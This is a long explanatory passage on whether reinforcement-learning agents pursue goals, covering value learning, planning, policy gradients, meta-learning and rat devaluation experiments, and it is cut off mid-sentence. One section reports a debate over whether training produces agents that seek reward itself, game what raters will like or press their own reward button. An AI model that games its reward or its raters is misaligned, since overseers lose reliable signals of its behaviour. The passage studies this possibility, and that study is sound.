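# Can a learned system pursue an outcome it was never directly rewarded for? Testing goal-directedness in reinforcement-learning agents

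## What it means to pursue an unrewarded outcome

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, and the training process scores what happens with a number called the reward, then adjusts the system so that behaviour that came before a high reward becomes more likely. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. Psychologists study a similar process in animals, where the reward is an event, such as a mouthful of food, that strengthens the behaviour before it.

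People who train animals or programs talk about what the animal or program is trying to get. This seems harmless enough for a rat that presses a lever for food. It is harder to justify for an outcome (a state or event in the world that an action can bring about) that training never rewarded. Can a system trained by reward come to aim at such an outcome, and how could anyone tell?

### A box with two levers

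Most of the vocabulary is in the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). As an example, suppose a simulated rat is in a box with two levers. The left lever drops a food pellet into a tray, and the right lever squirts sugar water into the same tray. The program that moves the rat is the agent. At every step, it observes the state of the box (where the rat stands, what the tray holds) and picks an action. The policy is the trained mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. The programmer gives a reward of 1 when the rat eats a pellet, 0.5 when it drinks the sugar water, and 0 for everything else, including lever presses.

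An agent that cared only about the next reward would have no reason to press a lever. So the thing to maximise is the return, the total reward from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a rat that presses the left lever, walks to the tray and eats receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. Pressing the right lever leads to a return of 0.405. The value of a state, or of an action in a state, is the return the agent can expect from there, given how it behaves afterwards.

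The agent has to learn these values from experience. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains one common method, Q-learning. The agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After acting, it moves that estimate towards R + γQ(s′, a′), which is the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the state it has now reached. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and each update moves it halfway to its target. The first time the rat gets a pellet, only the estimate for eating rises, from 0 to 0.5. On the second round, the estimate for walking to the tray rises to 0.225, because walking led to a state where eating already had a positive estimate. On the third round, the estimate for pressing the lever rises to about 0.1. After enough rounds, the estimates for eating, walking and pressing settle near 1, 0.9 and 0.81,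 even though walking and pressing never earned any reward themselves.

### The puzzle

This partly explains why a trained agent does unrewarded things, but it doesn't show that the agent is pursuing an outcome. If the agent has stored only a value of 0.81 for the left lever (a cached value), then nothing in the agent records that the lever leads to a food pellet rather than to something else worth 0.81.

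Psychologists faced this problem before reinforcement-learning researchers did. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, an early and still influential account of learning, holds that a reinforcer strengthens the link between a situation and the response an animal made in it. Taken strictly, this means a trained rat presses a lever because the lever is in front of it. The rat isn't seeking the food pellet, let alone an outcome that training never rewarded. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) accepts the law as a way to think about habits but not as a full theory, because rats also do things it cannot explain. We therefore need to ask what it would take for an agent to seek a rewarded outcome before asking how it could seek an unrewarded one.

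In their textbook, Sutton and Barto write that the agent's sole objective is to maximise its total reward. They also put forward the "reward hypothesis", that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising expected cumulative reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to establish when that is true. As Abel and Ho (2026) summarise the answer in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a reward function can represent a preference over policies exactly when the preference satisfies the four classical axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about time and discounting. This result concerns whether a designer can write a goal down as a reward. Neither it nor the textbook account addresses whether the trained policy has that goal.

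Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a trained policy generally won't pursue reward itself. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, and those were probably about rubbish. Computations about reward get stronger only if they were already helping to drive the behaviour. Turner also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the environment, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as reaching the goal.

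Turner later restricted the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from reward without building a model of the environment. The argument is about mechanism and isn't based on experiments, so it can't show which outcome a particular agent pursues. It does show that one cannot infer that outcome from the reward function alone.

### What the outcome had to do with reward

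How surprising it would be for an agent to seek some outcome depends on the part that outcome played in training. The box has room for four cases:

- Reward followed the outcome itself: the rat eats a pellet.
- The outcome earned nothing but lay on the path to reward: a pellet lands in the tray.
- The outcome occurred during training and made no difference to reward: a lamp comes on whenever the rat stands in the far corner.
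- The agent never encountered the outcome: the box has a door, which stayed locked throughout.

In the ordinary case, the outcome is one the agent was directly rewarded for, such as eating a food pellet, and the only open question is whether the agent presses the lever to get the pellet or presses it without that goal.

Suppose an agent is rewarded for eating, and putting a pellet in the tray leads to a meal. The agent then has a good reason to fill the tray, so seeing it do so is very weak evidence that it would continue once filling the tray no longer led to a meal. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning and never for taking pieces, since a program rewarded for captures might find a way to take pieces at the cost of losing the game. This advice is sensible, but a program trained this way will still come to rate captures highly because they mostly help it win.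 We would have to test whether it would still make captures when they lose the game.

The lamp is a clearer case because reward never favoured lighting it. Suppose the experimenter changes the box so that the levers work only when the lamp is on, and shows the rat this without training it to light the lamp. If the rat then goes straight to the far corner, it must have learned that going there turns on the lamp at a time when this was of no use to it. Psychologists call this latent learning. A rat that kept lighting the lamp with nothing to gain would be stranger and would need a different explanation.

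The agent has no experience with the open door. It could pursue that outcome only if it worked out what opens doors from other things it has learned, or if it had the knowledge before reinforcement learning began. A simulated rat trained from scratch has no such prior knowledge, but a language model does, because it has already read about an enormous number of outcomes. Turner remarks that this pretraining changes the computations that reward acts on, in ways the essay does not analyse.

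These boundaries are less firm than they appear in the list. If pellets are the only brown things in the box, reward for eating pellets is also reward for eating brown things. So before calling an outcome unrewarded, researchers need to check what actually went along with reward in training, rather than rely on what the designer intended to reward.

### Knowing how, means and ends

Being able to reach an outcome is different from pursuing it as a means to something else, and both are different from pursuing it for its own sake. Most people know how to get to the airport, some are on their way there now because they have a flight, and a few plane-spotters simply like airports. Nobody infers that a person likes airports from the fact that they know how to get to one, but the equivalent mistake is much easier to make with trained agents.

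In the lamp example, one claim is that the agent knows how to turn the lamp on. A stronger claim is that it seeks the lamp as a means to what the light leads to, such as working levers. A third claim is that it seeks the lamp as an end, and would do so even if nothing followed.

Each of these needs its own evidence. To show knowledge, an experimenter can give the agent a reason to want the light and see whether it goes to the corner without searching. To show that the light is a means, the experimenter can cut the connection between the light and the levers, make sure the agent has registered the change, and see whether it stops pursuing the light. If it continues, the light might have become an end.

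A rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it no longer eats may have come to value a full tray, or it may press the lever out of habit whenever it sees one. Its persistence is consistent with both explanations, so an experimenter must rule out habit before concluding that the rat is pursuing a full tray as an end in itself.

### Goal-directed action and habit

Animal psychologists call an action goal-directed when the agent performs it because it represents the action as causing an outcome that it currently values. Dickinson and Pérez (2018), in *Actions and Habits*, divide this into a belief criterion (the agent believes that the action causes the outcome) and a desire criterion (the agent desires the outcome), and they describe the action as the product of a practical inference from the belief and the desire. Philosophers dispute whether "belief" and "desire" are the right words for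 a rat or a program, but the two conditions can be given plainer names.

Goal-directed action requires an animal to combine its knowledge of what an action causes with the value it places on the outcome. The review *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* notes that such action can break down because the causal knowledge is faulty, because the valuing is faulty, or because the animal fails to combine them. In the last case, a rat could know that the left lever yields pellets, no longer want pellets, and press the lever anyway.

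That last rat has a habit, which is an action that a situation triggers regardless of the current value of its outcome. As Bouton describes it, the animal keeps pressing for a pellet that it would reject if offered. Habits are normal and presumably free the animal's attention for other things, but they work poorly when circumstances change.

Abel and Ho argue that the advantage of a goal is that it combines with other things the agent knows. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching prevents it will start to stretch, even if nobody rewards the stretching. Goals also combine with each other in ways that behaviours alone do not. In their example, a rat has one best route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and another for the big cheese and a small pink one. A rat that averages the two routes may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, whereas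 a rat that combines the goals before planning its route collects all three.

This literature uses "instrumental" in two senses. Butlin counts a Q-learning program as capable of instrumental behaviour, because training selects its outputs for their contribution to later reward, and takes this as grounds for calling the program an agent. By the psychologists' test, the same behaviour looks like a habit if only a cached value drives it. These views are compatible, because Butlin is asking how the behaviour came about, while the two conditions above concern what controls it now. Demonstrating instrumental behaviour in Butlin's sense therefore doesn't establish whether the system is pursuing a goal.

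### Why a test has to change something

Two different programs could operate the levers in the box. The first stores a value of 0.81 for the left lever and 0.405 for the right, and presses whichever has the higher value. The second stores the facts that left gives pellets, right gives sugar water, a pellet is worth 1 and a drink is worth 0.5. Each round, it works out the consequences of pressing each lever and picks the better one, which is model-based planning in its simplest form. Both programs press left every round and earn the same return. Watching more rounds would not tell them apart, because their behavior would differ only if something changed.

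Suppose the pellets then become worthless, and both programs learn this by tasting one away from the levers. The planner recalculates. Left is now worth 0 and right is still worth 0.405, so it presses right on its next turn. The other program still has 0.81 stored for the left lever and keeps pressing it. It will switch only after it has pressed, walked and eaten enough times for the pellets' lower value to spread back to the lever, as their higher value did earlier. To detect the difference, experimenters therefore have to test the agent before it can relearn, as the classic experiments on rats do.

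The second lever helps show why a rat presses less after its food has lost value. The rat may simply be queasy, or may have come to dislike the box. Those explanations are much weaker if it stops pressing the pellet lever but keeps pressing the sugar-water lever. Dickinson and Pérez build this specificity into the belief criterion, which requires the change in value to act through the relation between the particular action and its outcome.

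It is just as easy to mistake a goal-directed action for a habit. An agent that carries on as before after an experimenter tries to devalue an outcome may be acting from habit, or the attempt may have failed to change the outcome's value to the agent. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation procedures lead researchers to make this mistake.

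All this suggests that anyone assessing a trained system should first examine its training, to find out what accompanied reward and whether the learning method could have stored anything about outcomes. The next step is to change the value of an outcome the agent already works for, since an agent that ignores such a change for pellets gives little reason to expect better with lamps. The assessor can then ask for outcomes that were never targets. If the agent pursues one, the assessor can disconnect it from whatever it used to lead to and check whether the agent still pursues it. Looking inside the network is more useful after these tests, because there is then a specific difference in behaviour to explain. Only then can the assessor say which claim the results support (knowing how, seeking as a means, or seeking as an end) and how far beyond the tested conditions it is likely to hold.

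## What different learning methods can produce

An assessor can learn a lot about an agent from its training method before running any tests. A program that stores one number per lever cannot respond to new information about the pellets. Other methods, including most of those used to train large networks, can produce several different kinds of agent.

### The two levers in numbers

In a slightly different box from before, pressing a lever opens a hatch on the same side, and the rat then reaches in and finds a pellet (left) or sugar water (right). The pellet and the sugar water now each earn a reward of 1, the press earns 0, and the discount rate is 0.9. Pressing either lever is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so a trained rat has no reason to prefer one over the other.

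The experimenter now feeds the rat some pellets in another cage and makes it ill, so that a pellet is worth −1. The rat has not pressed a lever since. When it returns, the value it assigns to the left lever depends on what it stored during training.

If the agent stored cached values, it still values the left lever at 0.9. *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014) describes such a system as a look-up table of predicted rewards. The table is quick to consult but uses experience inefficiently, because it doesn't record which events lead to which. Researchers call such methods model-free.

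A model-based method keeps that information as an estimate, learned from experience, of which state and reward follow each action (*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, 2023). The planning rat works out that the left lever opens the left hatch, that the hatch holds a pellet, and that a pellet is worth −1. It therefore values the left lever at 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 and presses the other one.

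The successor representation lies somewhere between the two. For each action, the rat stores how many times it can expect to reach each outcome afterwards, counting later visits for less, and it stores the value of each outcome separately. To value the left lever, it multiplies and adds:

value of left = (discounted pellets × value of a pellet) + (discounted drinks × value of a drink)

Before the illness this was 0.9 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 0.9. Afterwards it is 0.9 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −0.9. The rat avoids the left lever, as the planner does, but without looking ahead.

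To separate the planner from the successor representation, the experimenter can change which outcome follows an event, for example by making the left hatch supply sugar water. The experimenter places the rat in front of the open hatch a few times and lets it drink, again without any pressing. The planner combines the new fact with its existing model of the lever and values pressing at 0.9. The successor representation has corrected its entry for the hatch, but its entry for the lever came from earlier presses and still holds 0.9 pellets and no drinks. It therefore values pressing at −0.9, and the rat avoids a lever that would get it a drink.

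| Value of the left lever | After training | Pellets now worth −1 | Left hatch now gives sugar water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Successor representation | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Model-based planning | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |

The cached value is correct in the last column only by coincidence. The experimenter can show this by switching the right hatch to pellets as well. The planner then presses left, the successor representation presses right and gets a pellet, and the rat with cached values has no preference.

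### Replay and chunking

Real systems mix these methods, which makes the predictions less clear-cut. An architecture called DYNA chooses actions using only cached values, but when idle it uses a model to retrain those values by replaying past situations and simulating what would follow. A DYNA rat tested immediately after its illness would still press the left lever. After a night of replay, its cached value for that lever would have fallen towards −0.9, so it would pass the test without planning at the lever.

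Gershman and colleagues found signs of something similar in people. Their participants learned that choice A led to a green screen and choice B to a blue one, and then that A paid more than B. In a separate stage, they learned that the blue screen offered much larger payments. They then chose between A and B again, in a round that ended before either screen appeared. A planner should have ignored the blue screen because it could no longer reach it, and a simple cached-value learner would not have linked the screen's new value to B. People still shifted towards B, but the shift was weaker when they had to do a demanding second task during the blue-screen stage. DYNA predicts both results, though Gershman and colleagues accept that other versions of the standard models could probably reproduce them. This suggests that assessors should record how long the system had, and what it was doing, between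 the change in value and the test.

Planners can also fail a devaluation test, even if they have no cached values. In *Habits as action sequences*, Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) propose that practice joins single actions into sequences, and that people and animals then plan over whole sequences. Such a planner considers only where a sequence ends, so it misses a change in any outcome before the end. They cite a monkey that had learned to press several buttons for a reward and carried on to the last button even when the reward came early. In their own experiment, 15 people made two choices in a row, and the best second choice depended on the result of the first. After a win, participants who repeated their first choice tended to repeat the second too, regardless of what the first had led to this time.

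### How a policy gradient uses reward

Many modern systems store neither a table of values nor a model. Policy-gradient methods adjust a network that turns observations directly into probabilities of actions. Leaving out some refinements, the update used by Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, is:

Δθ = α × (G − V(s)) × ∇ log π(a | s)

- θ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and Δθ is the change to them.
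- π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action a, which it has just taken in situation s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely.
- G is the return that followed, and V(s) is an estimate of the return to expect from that situation. The difference is positive if things went better than expected and negative if they went worse.
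- α is a small constant that sets the size of the step.

Suppose a single weight controls how often the rat presses left, which is currently half the time. The rat presses left and gets a return of 0.9, which is 0.4 more than the 0.5 it expected. The direction term for a standard policy of this kind is 0.5, so with α at 1 the weight rises by 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. This raises the probability of pressing left from 50% to about 55%. If the rat had expected 0.9, the pellet would not have changed the weight.

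Reward enters this formula only as part of a number that scales the change, not as part of s, the network's observation. Once training stops, the policy acts the same way whether or not anyone still computes a reward. The update also has no term for the kind of outcome, so a return of 0.9 from sugar water would have had the same effect on that press. If the network observes only the levers and has no memory, making the rat ill in another cage cannot affect its pressing, and it will have to relearn by pressing, much like a rat with cached values.

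However, a designer can also give the network its last reward as an observation. Reward then informs the next action as well as scaling the changes to the weights, so an assessor needs to know whether the network receives this input.

### Whether the policy comes to want reward

Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* relies on this reading of the update. The essay defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A rat of this kind would choose a reward of 1 and no pellet over a pellet and no reward. Turner sees no reason to expect the update to generally produce such an agent, because reward mostly strengthens computations about the task.

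Turner imagines a robot that tidies a blue room. If its early policy hit on the rule "put the rubbish away if that leads to reward", training might strengthen that rule. Turner asks why the policy would be any more likely to hit on it than on "put the rubbish away if that leads to a blue wall".

The essay also responds to theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms will find the policy with the highest return. These theorems assume that the algorithm takes account of every state, however remote. If some drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, such an algorithm would eventually pass that high value back, state by state, to wherever the agent is now, and the agent would set off to get it. Real agents don't explore like this, since one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner also thinks that selecting for high reward during training doesn't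 show that an agent will aim at reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly aim at other things.

The comparison with the blue wall is weaker than it looks. Predicting reward would help the robot a great deal in choosing what to do, but predicting the wall's colour never helps, because the wall is blue whatever the robot does. In the comments below the essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a related argument. If a system understands the world well, he says, a policy of doing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outscore a policy of trying to complete the task, so he usually expects training to select the reward-seeking policy over time. The formula does not prevent this. It strengthens actions that did better than expected, but it does not limit what the network can represent when choosing them, and that includes its own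 reward.

How much a reward-predicting policy gains depends on how often reward and task success differ in training. If the rat gets a reward of 1 exactly when it eats a pellet, a policy that aims at reward gets no more of it than one that aims at pellets. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, points out that reward and task success nearly always differ slightly when people supply the reward. A system could then almost always do a little better by working out what its raters will like. Steven Byrnes answers that other features of training, such as a penalty on complicated solutions, could outweigh this slight advantage. Byrnes would soften Turner's "won't" to "won't necessarily", and the formula doesn't support a much stronger claim.

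Jacob Cannell objects that an agent able to foresee how reward will change it must already be a planner, and that a planner that foresees a higher reward should pursue it. Turner thinks the agent might hold back, as people avoid a vice because they know they would become addicted. An agent that cares about tidying rubbish can foresee that pressing its own reward button would turn it into an agent that cares about buttons, and that the rubbish would then be left untidied.

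Byrnes's earlier essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* considers agents whose designers build in both a model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. These agents plan to bring about whatever the learned estimate rates highly. When an unexpected reward arrives, the learning process gives credit to whatever the agent was considering at the time, which might be food, friendship or, occasionally, the reward signal itself. Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak drive for reward, in which the agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He expects the weak drive to be more likely.

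The drive might also not appear at all. A child who has learned that sweets are rewarding already predicts the reward from sweets. Learning later that certain brain signals predict the same reward doesn't make the child want those signals, because the reward is already expected and so drives no further learning. In the policy-gradient formula, this corresponds to G − V(s) being zero. Whether an agent comes to want reward would then depend partly on what it learned to want first. Researchers have to measure this because they can't infer it from the reward function or the update rule.

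### How a network can learn to plan

A learning method that doesn't use a model of the world can still produce a network that contains one. If predicting consequences leads to higher returns, the update will favour weights that predict consequences, even though nobody designed the network to do so.

In meta-reinforcement learning, slow changes to a network's weights produce a network whose activity does its own, much faster learning. Wang and Kurth-Nelson describe three conditions under which this happens. The network must be recurrent, meaning that its activity at one moment feeds into the next, which gives it a memory. Its inputs must carry information about recent actions and rewards. It must also train on a series of related tasks, so that no fixed response works for long.

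In a simple demonstration, a network chose repeatedly between two options that gave rewards with different probabilities, which changed from one episode to the next. After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network new episodes. It still tried both options and settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms written for this task. Since the weights could no longer change, the learning must have happened in the network's activity.

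They then trained networks on the two-step task, which psychologists use to distinguish planning from simple repetition. In this version, the player presses button A or button B. Button A leads to room 1 with probability 0.8 and to room 2 with probability 0.2, and button B does the reverse. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. On each trial, there is a 2.5% chance that the two rooms swap reward probabilities.

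Trials with an unusual transition distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose the player presses A, happens to land in room 2, and gets a reward. A learner that repeats whatever was rewarded will press A again, while a planner will conclude that room 2 is probably the good one and switch to B, which usually leads there. If room 2 is the good one, pressing B leads to a reward 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and pressing A only 26%.

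A model-free training method apparently produced model-based behaviour in eight networks. The researchers trained the networks for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, froze the weights, and tested them on 300 more episodes. The networks switched or repeated their choices as a planner would. In one network analysed more closely, the difference between expected and received reward also closely followed a planner's predictions (r² = 0.89). It was essentially unrelated to the part of a model-free learner's predictions that differed from the planner's.

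### Simpler strategies that look like planning

A player can produce the same pattern by memorising four rules: press A after a reward in room 1, B after no reward in room 1, B after a reward in room 2, and A after no reward in room 2. The player can follow these rules without predicting where a button leads. Wang and Kurth-Nelson had some protection against an explanation this simple, because the rules depend only on the last trial and they also checked how events several trials back influenced each choice.

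A slightly better strategy is harder to rule out. The player keeps a belief about which room is currently good, updates it after each trial, and has memorised which button to press for each belief. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, a study of the two-step task, warns that this kind of behaviour can look like model-based planning and may be difficult to distinguish from it by behaviour alone. The close match to a planner's predictions doesn't rule out this strategy, because the planner that Wang and Kurth-Nelson used for comparison also tracked a belief about which room was good. A player with the same belief and two memorised buttons should match those predictions about as well as one that plans.

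Later work suggests that the networks do use this strategy. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted several families of models to their choices. Planning models and belief-tracking models both fitted well overall, but only the belief-tracking model gave trial-by-trial probabilities consistent with the networks'. Networks came closer to belief tracking as they received more training. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, reached a similar conclusion by examining how a trained agent's preference shifted after each kind of trial. The shifts resembled simple Bayesian inference, in which evidence updates a belief, rather than model-based reinforcement learning.

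The training explains why. The good room kept changing, so a network had to keep track of it. But button A led mostly to room 1 in every episode, so a network could store the best button for each belief in its weights, instead of working it out, without doing any worse. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* suggests occasionally reversing these transitions, which makes pure belief tracking much more complicated, while a planner only has to relearn where the buttons lead. Switching the supplies behind the hatches uses the same idea.

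None of this shows that recurrent networks cannot learn to plan, and researchers have also looked for planning directly in the internal activity of other networks. Designers can also make planning easier for a network. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) gave a network a separate module that could recall a memory or simulate a future action on request. Each request slightly reduced the network's reward. The network learned when a simulation was worth the lost reward, but the designers had built in the ability to simulate. An assessor who found planning in such a system would need to know which parts of it were learned and which were built in.

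### Whether the two tests agree in people

If planning scores on the two-step task reliably correlated with sensitivity to devaluation, an assessor could use one test in place of the other. Three studies have compared the two tests in people.

In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014) taught men to choose pictures that delivered chocolate milk or tomato juice. They then fed them chocolate pudding or tomato soup until they wanted no more, and tested whether they stopped choosing the matching drink. Sensitivity to the drink's loss of value correlated strongly with planning on the two-step task (0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation fell to 0.50 when the planning score came from a fitted computational model. Only 13 men were in the final comparison, so neither figure is precise.

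In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) ran a larger study online. Ninety participants played two-step games for gold and silver coins, then learned that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worthless. Each choice cost one cent, so participants had a reason to stop playing for that colour. Those who had planned more during the games were more likely to stop. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which 95 people had to choose between a coin that still had value and one that did not.

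Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016), in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, found weaker agreement. They asked 28 people to respond quickly to pictures that led to valuable outcomes and to hold back for pictures whose outcomes had lost their value. Scores on this task had a correlation of 0.43 with scores for planning, so the two shared less than a fifth of their variation. General cognitive abilities, such as visual short-term memory, seemed to explain at least part of the correlation.

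In all three studies, the tendency to simply repeat rewarded choices did not predict who would ignore a devaluation. People who ignored it planned less than others. These results fit the view that the tests overlap mainly in what they measure about planning.

The two-step task is therefore an imperfect substitute for devaluation tests in people, and there is less reason to trust it in networks. Participants in Gillan's first experiment played 200 trials, while each of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's networks played a million. Long practice gives memorised strategies a chance to develop, so a network's high planning score on a task it trained on is weak evidence about what it would do if an outcome lost its value.

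### What the method settles

A small program's learning method determines almost everything about its behavior. Someone who knows that the simulated rat uses Q-learning without replay can be certain that it will keep pressing left after its illness, so running the test would only check for bugs.

We can infer much less from the learning method when a large network is trained by policy gradient. If the network has fixed weights, no memory and no sight of the pellets, it cannot respond to a change in their value. If the same network has a memory and can observe what happens to the pellets, it might respond. If it also trained in many boxes where pellets were sometimes good and sometimes bad, it probably will respond, but it may have learned the response as one more skill, just as other networks learned which button goes with which room. A fair test needs a kind of change that training did not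 include.

Before testing, the assessor should therefore find out what the network observes (including whether it receives its own reward), how long it can remember, whether anything retrains it between the change and the test, and which facts about the environment varied during training. The last is especially hard to determine for a language model because of the text it was previously trained on. The assessor can then write down which lever each candidate explanation predicts the agent will press, and choose a test for which the predictions differ.

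## Lowering the value of a trained outcome

In an early experiment from the psychologist Edward Tolman's laboratory, rats ran a maze nine times and found bran mash at the end each time. On the tenth run they found sunflower seeds, which rats like less. On the eleventh they ran more slowly than before, and more slowly than rats that had only ever found seeds. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, takes this to mean that the rats had come to expect mash. But they found the seeds at the end of a run, so the disappointing meal might have weakened the running itself, as the law of effect describes. To rule this out, an experimenter has to lower the food's value somewhere else, while the animal isn't performing the action that earns it.

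### The four steps of a devaluation test

A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then takes the lever away, lets the rat eat some pellets, and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill for a while. After a few rounds of this, the rat leaves most of the pellets uneaten. Next, the experimenter puts the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything. Psychologists call this an extinction test. Finally, the experimenter offers the rat pellets again to confirm that it rejects them.

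The rat never falls ill after pressing, so the illness cannot weaken the pressing directly. In the extinction test, no bad-tasting pellets follow a press, so a rat that presses less from the outset must be using something it learned before the test. Every rat eventually stops pressing a lever that does nothing, however, so the test has to be short and the experimenter needs other rats for comparison.

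The comparison rats should get just as ill and eat just as many pellets. *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats* shows a simple way to do this, though its rats learned to expect sugar pellets after a signal, without having to press for them. On the first day, one group got 50 pellets, and then every rat got an injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness. On the second day, the other group got 50 pellets, and every rat got a harmless injection of salt water. Both groups had the same food and injections, but only the first had reason to connect the pellets with the illness. If only that group loses interest in earning pellets, the illness alone can't be the reason.

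Checking that an outcome has lost its value matters most when the rats keep pressing for it. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats that could choose between saccharin (a sweetener) and cocaine mostly chose saccharin. The researchers then made them ill after they drank it, and their intake fell from 26.9 ml to 4.3 ml, which is strong evidence that they had formed an aversion. Yet in the extinction test they still favoured the saccharin lever, much as rats without the aversion did. *Stimulus control of habits* used a different check. After the extinction test, the researchers let presses earn pellets again to see whether rats with an aversion would press less once the pellets were in front of them. They also counted how many pellets the rats left uneaten.

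### Adams and Dickinson's rats

Adams and Dickinson (1981) first reported the effect in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats received two foods, one for pressing a lever and the other regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in a second they alternated within each session. The experimental group then learned an aversion to the food it had worked for, while the control group learned an aversion to the other food. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group in the extinction test.

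Every rat had come to dislike one of its two foods, so a general loss of appetite should have slowed both groups equally. The groups differed in whether pressing had produced the food they disliked. Later tests, in which the rats could earn food again, showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a weaker aversion is unlikely to explain why the control rats kept pressing. A rat that had learned only to press when it saw the lever could not have taken the illness into account.

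Colwill and Rescorla went further in 1985 by teaching each rat two actions. As Blaisdell describes the experiment, a rat might press a lever for sugar solution and pull a chain for pellets. After the experimenters paired one of these foods with illness, the rat did less of whatever had earned that food but kept up the other action, which served as a control within the same animal.

Filling up on a food can devalue it, as illness can. In 1998, Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to press one lever for a salty carbohydrate drink and another for a lemon-flavoured one, then gave them an hour to fill up on one flavour just before the test. The rats pressed less on the lever that had earned that flavour. Both drinks contained the same carbohydrate, so the rats must have learned which lever produced which flavour, not merely that both levers gave food.

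Feeding an animal until it is full is quick and the effect wears off, so experimenters can test the same animal with each food in turn. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes the typical version, in which a rat also learns the two levers in separate sessions and doesn't see them together until the test. The rat has never been rewarded for choosing one lever over the other, so past reward for that choice cannot explain which one it picks.

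### How long it takes to form a habit

The devaluation effect doesn't always appear. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams first found that it depends on the amount of prior training. Rats with moderate training press less after the food loses its value, while rats with extensive training keep pressing as before. Many later studies have found the same thing. According to Blaisdell, some early failures to find the effect, including ones that Adams reported in 1982, occurred because the rats had not tasted the food again since their illness. An overtraining experiment is therefore more convincing if it also shows that the food lost its value for the overtrained animals.

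In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) come close to showing this. They held the mice's heads still so that a microscope could eventually follow the same neurons as a habit forms. The 27 mice pressed a lever for drops of a chocolate or vanilla drink, which became available at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds. Some trained on this schedule for two days and the rest for seven. Each mouse then had two ten-minute tests without any drink. Before one test it could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had worked for, and before the other it was given the other flavour.

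The mice with two days of training pressed much less after filling up on their own flavour than after filling up on the other. The mice with seven days of training pressed about equally often in both cases. They had drunk as much beforehand as the less trained mice, and a separate group of eight mice confirmed that filling up on one flavour made mice prefer the other. But neither result shows directly that the mice with seven days of training had had enough of their own flavour.

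A further experiment with 39 mice gives better evidence. Before the tests, the researchers used a drug to quieten the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier work had linked to habits. With this region quietened, overtrained mice pressed less after filling up on their own flavour. Pressing did not change in overtrained control mice, which got the same drug but lacked the engineered receptor it acts on. So the usual 45 minutes of drinking seems to devalue the flavour for an overtrained mouse, but activity in this region apparently keeps the mouse pressing anyway.

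Whether an action becomes a habit depends on more than the amount of training. Bouton describes rats whose lever presses could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. Their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, though rats with constant access to a working lever can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. In a follow-up, rats that earned a pellet during every tone formed a habit, but rats that earned one during only half of the tones did not, even with the same number of rewarded presses. Bouton suspects that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the result is predictable.

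These habits weren't permanent either, since a change of surroundings or unexpected food could make the behaviour goal-directed again. A devaluation result therefore describes an action under the test conditions, not a fixed property of the animal.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Instead of making the food worse, an experimenter can make the action pointless. Suppose a pellet arrives in 5% of the seconds in which a rat presses, and never otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that one also arrives in 5% of the seconds without a press. The pellets are as good as ever, and pressing leads to them as often as before, but it now makes no difference:

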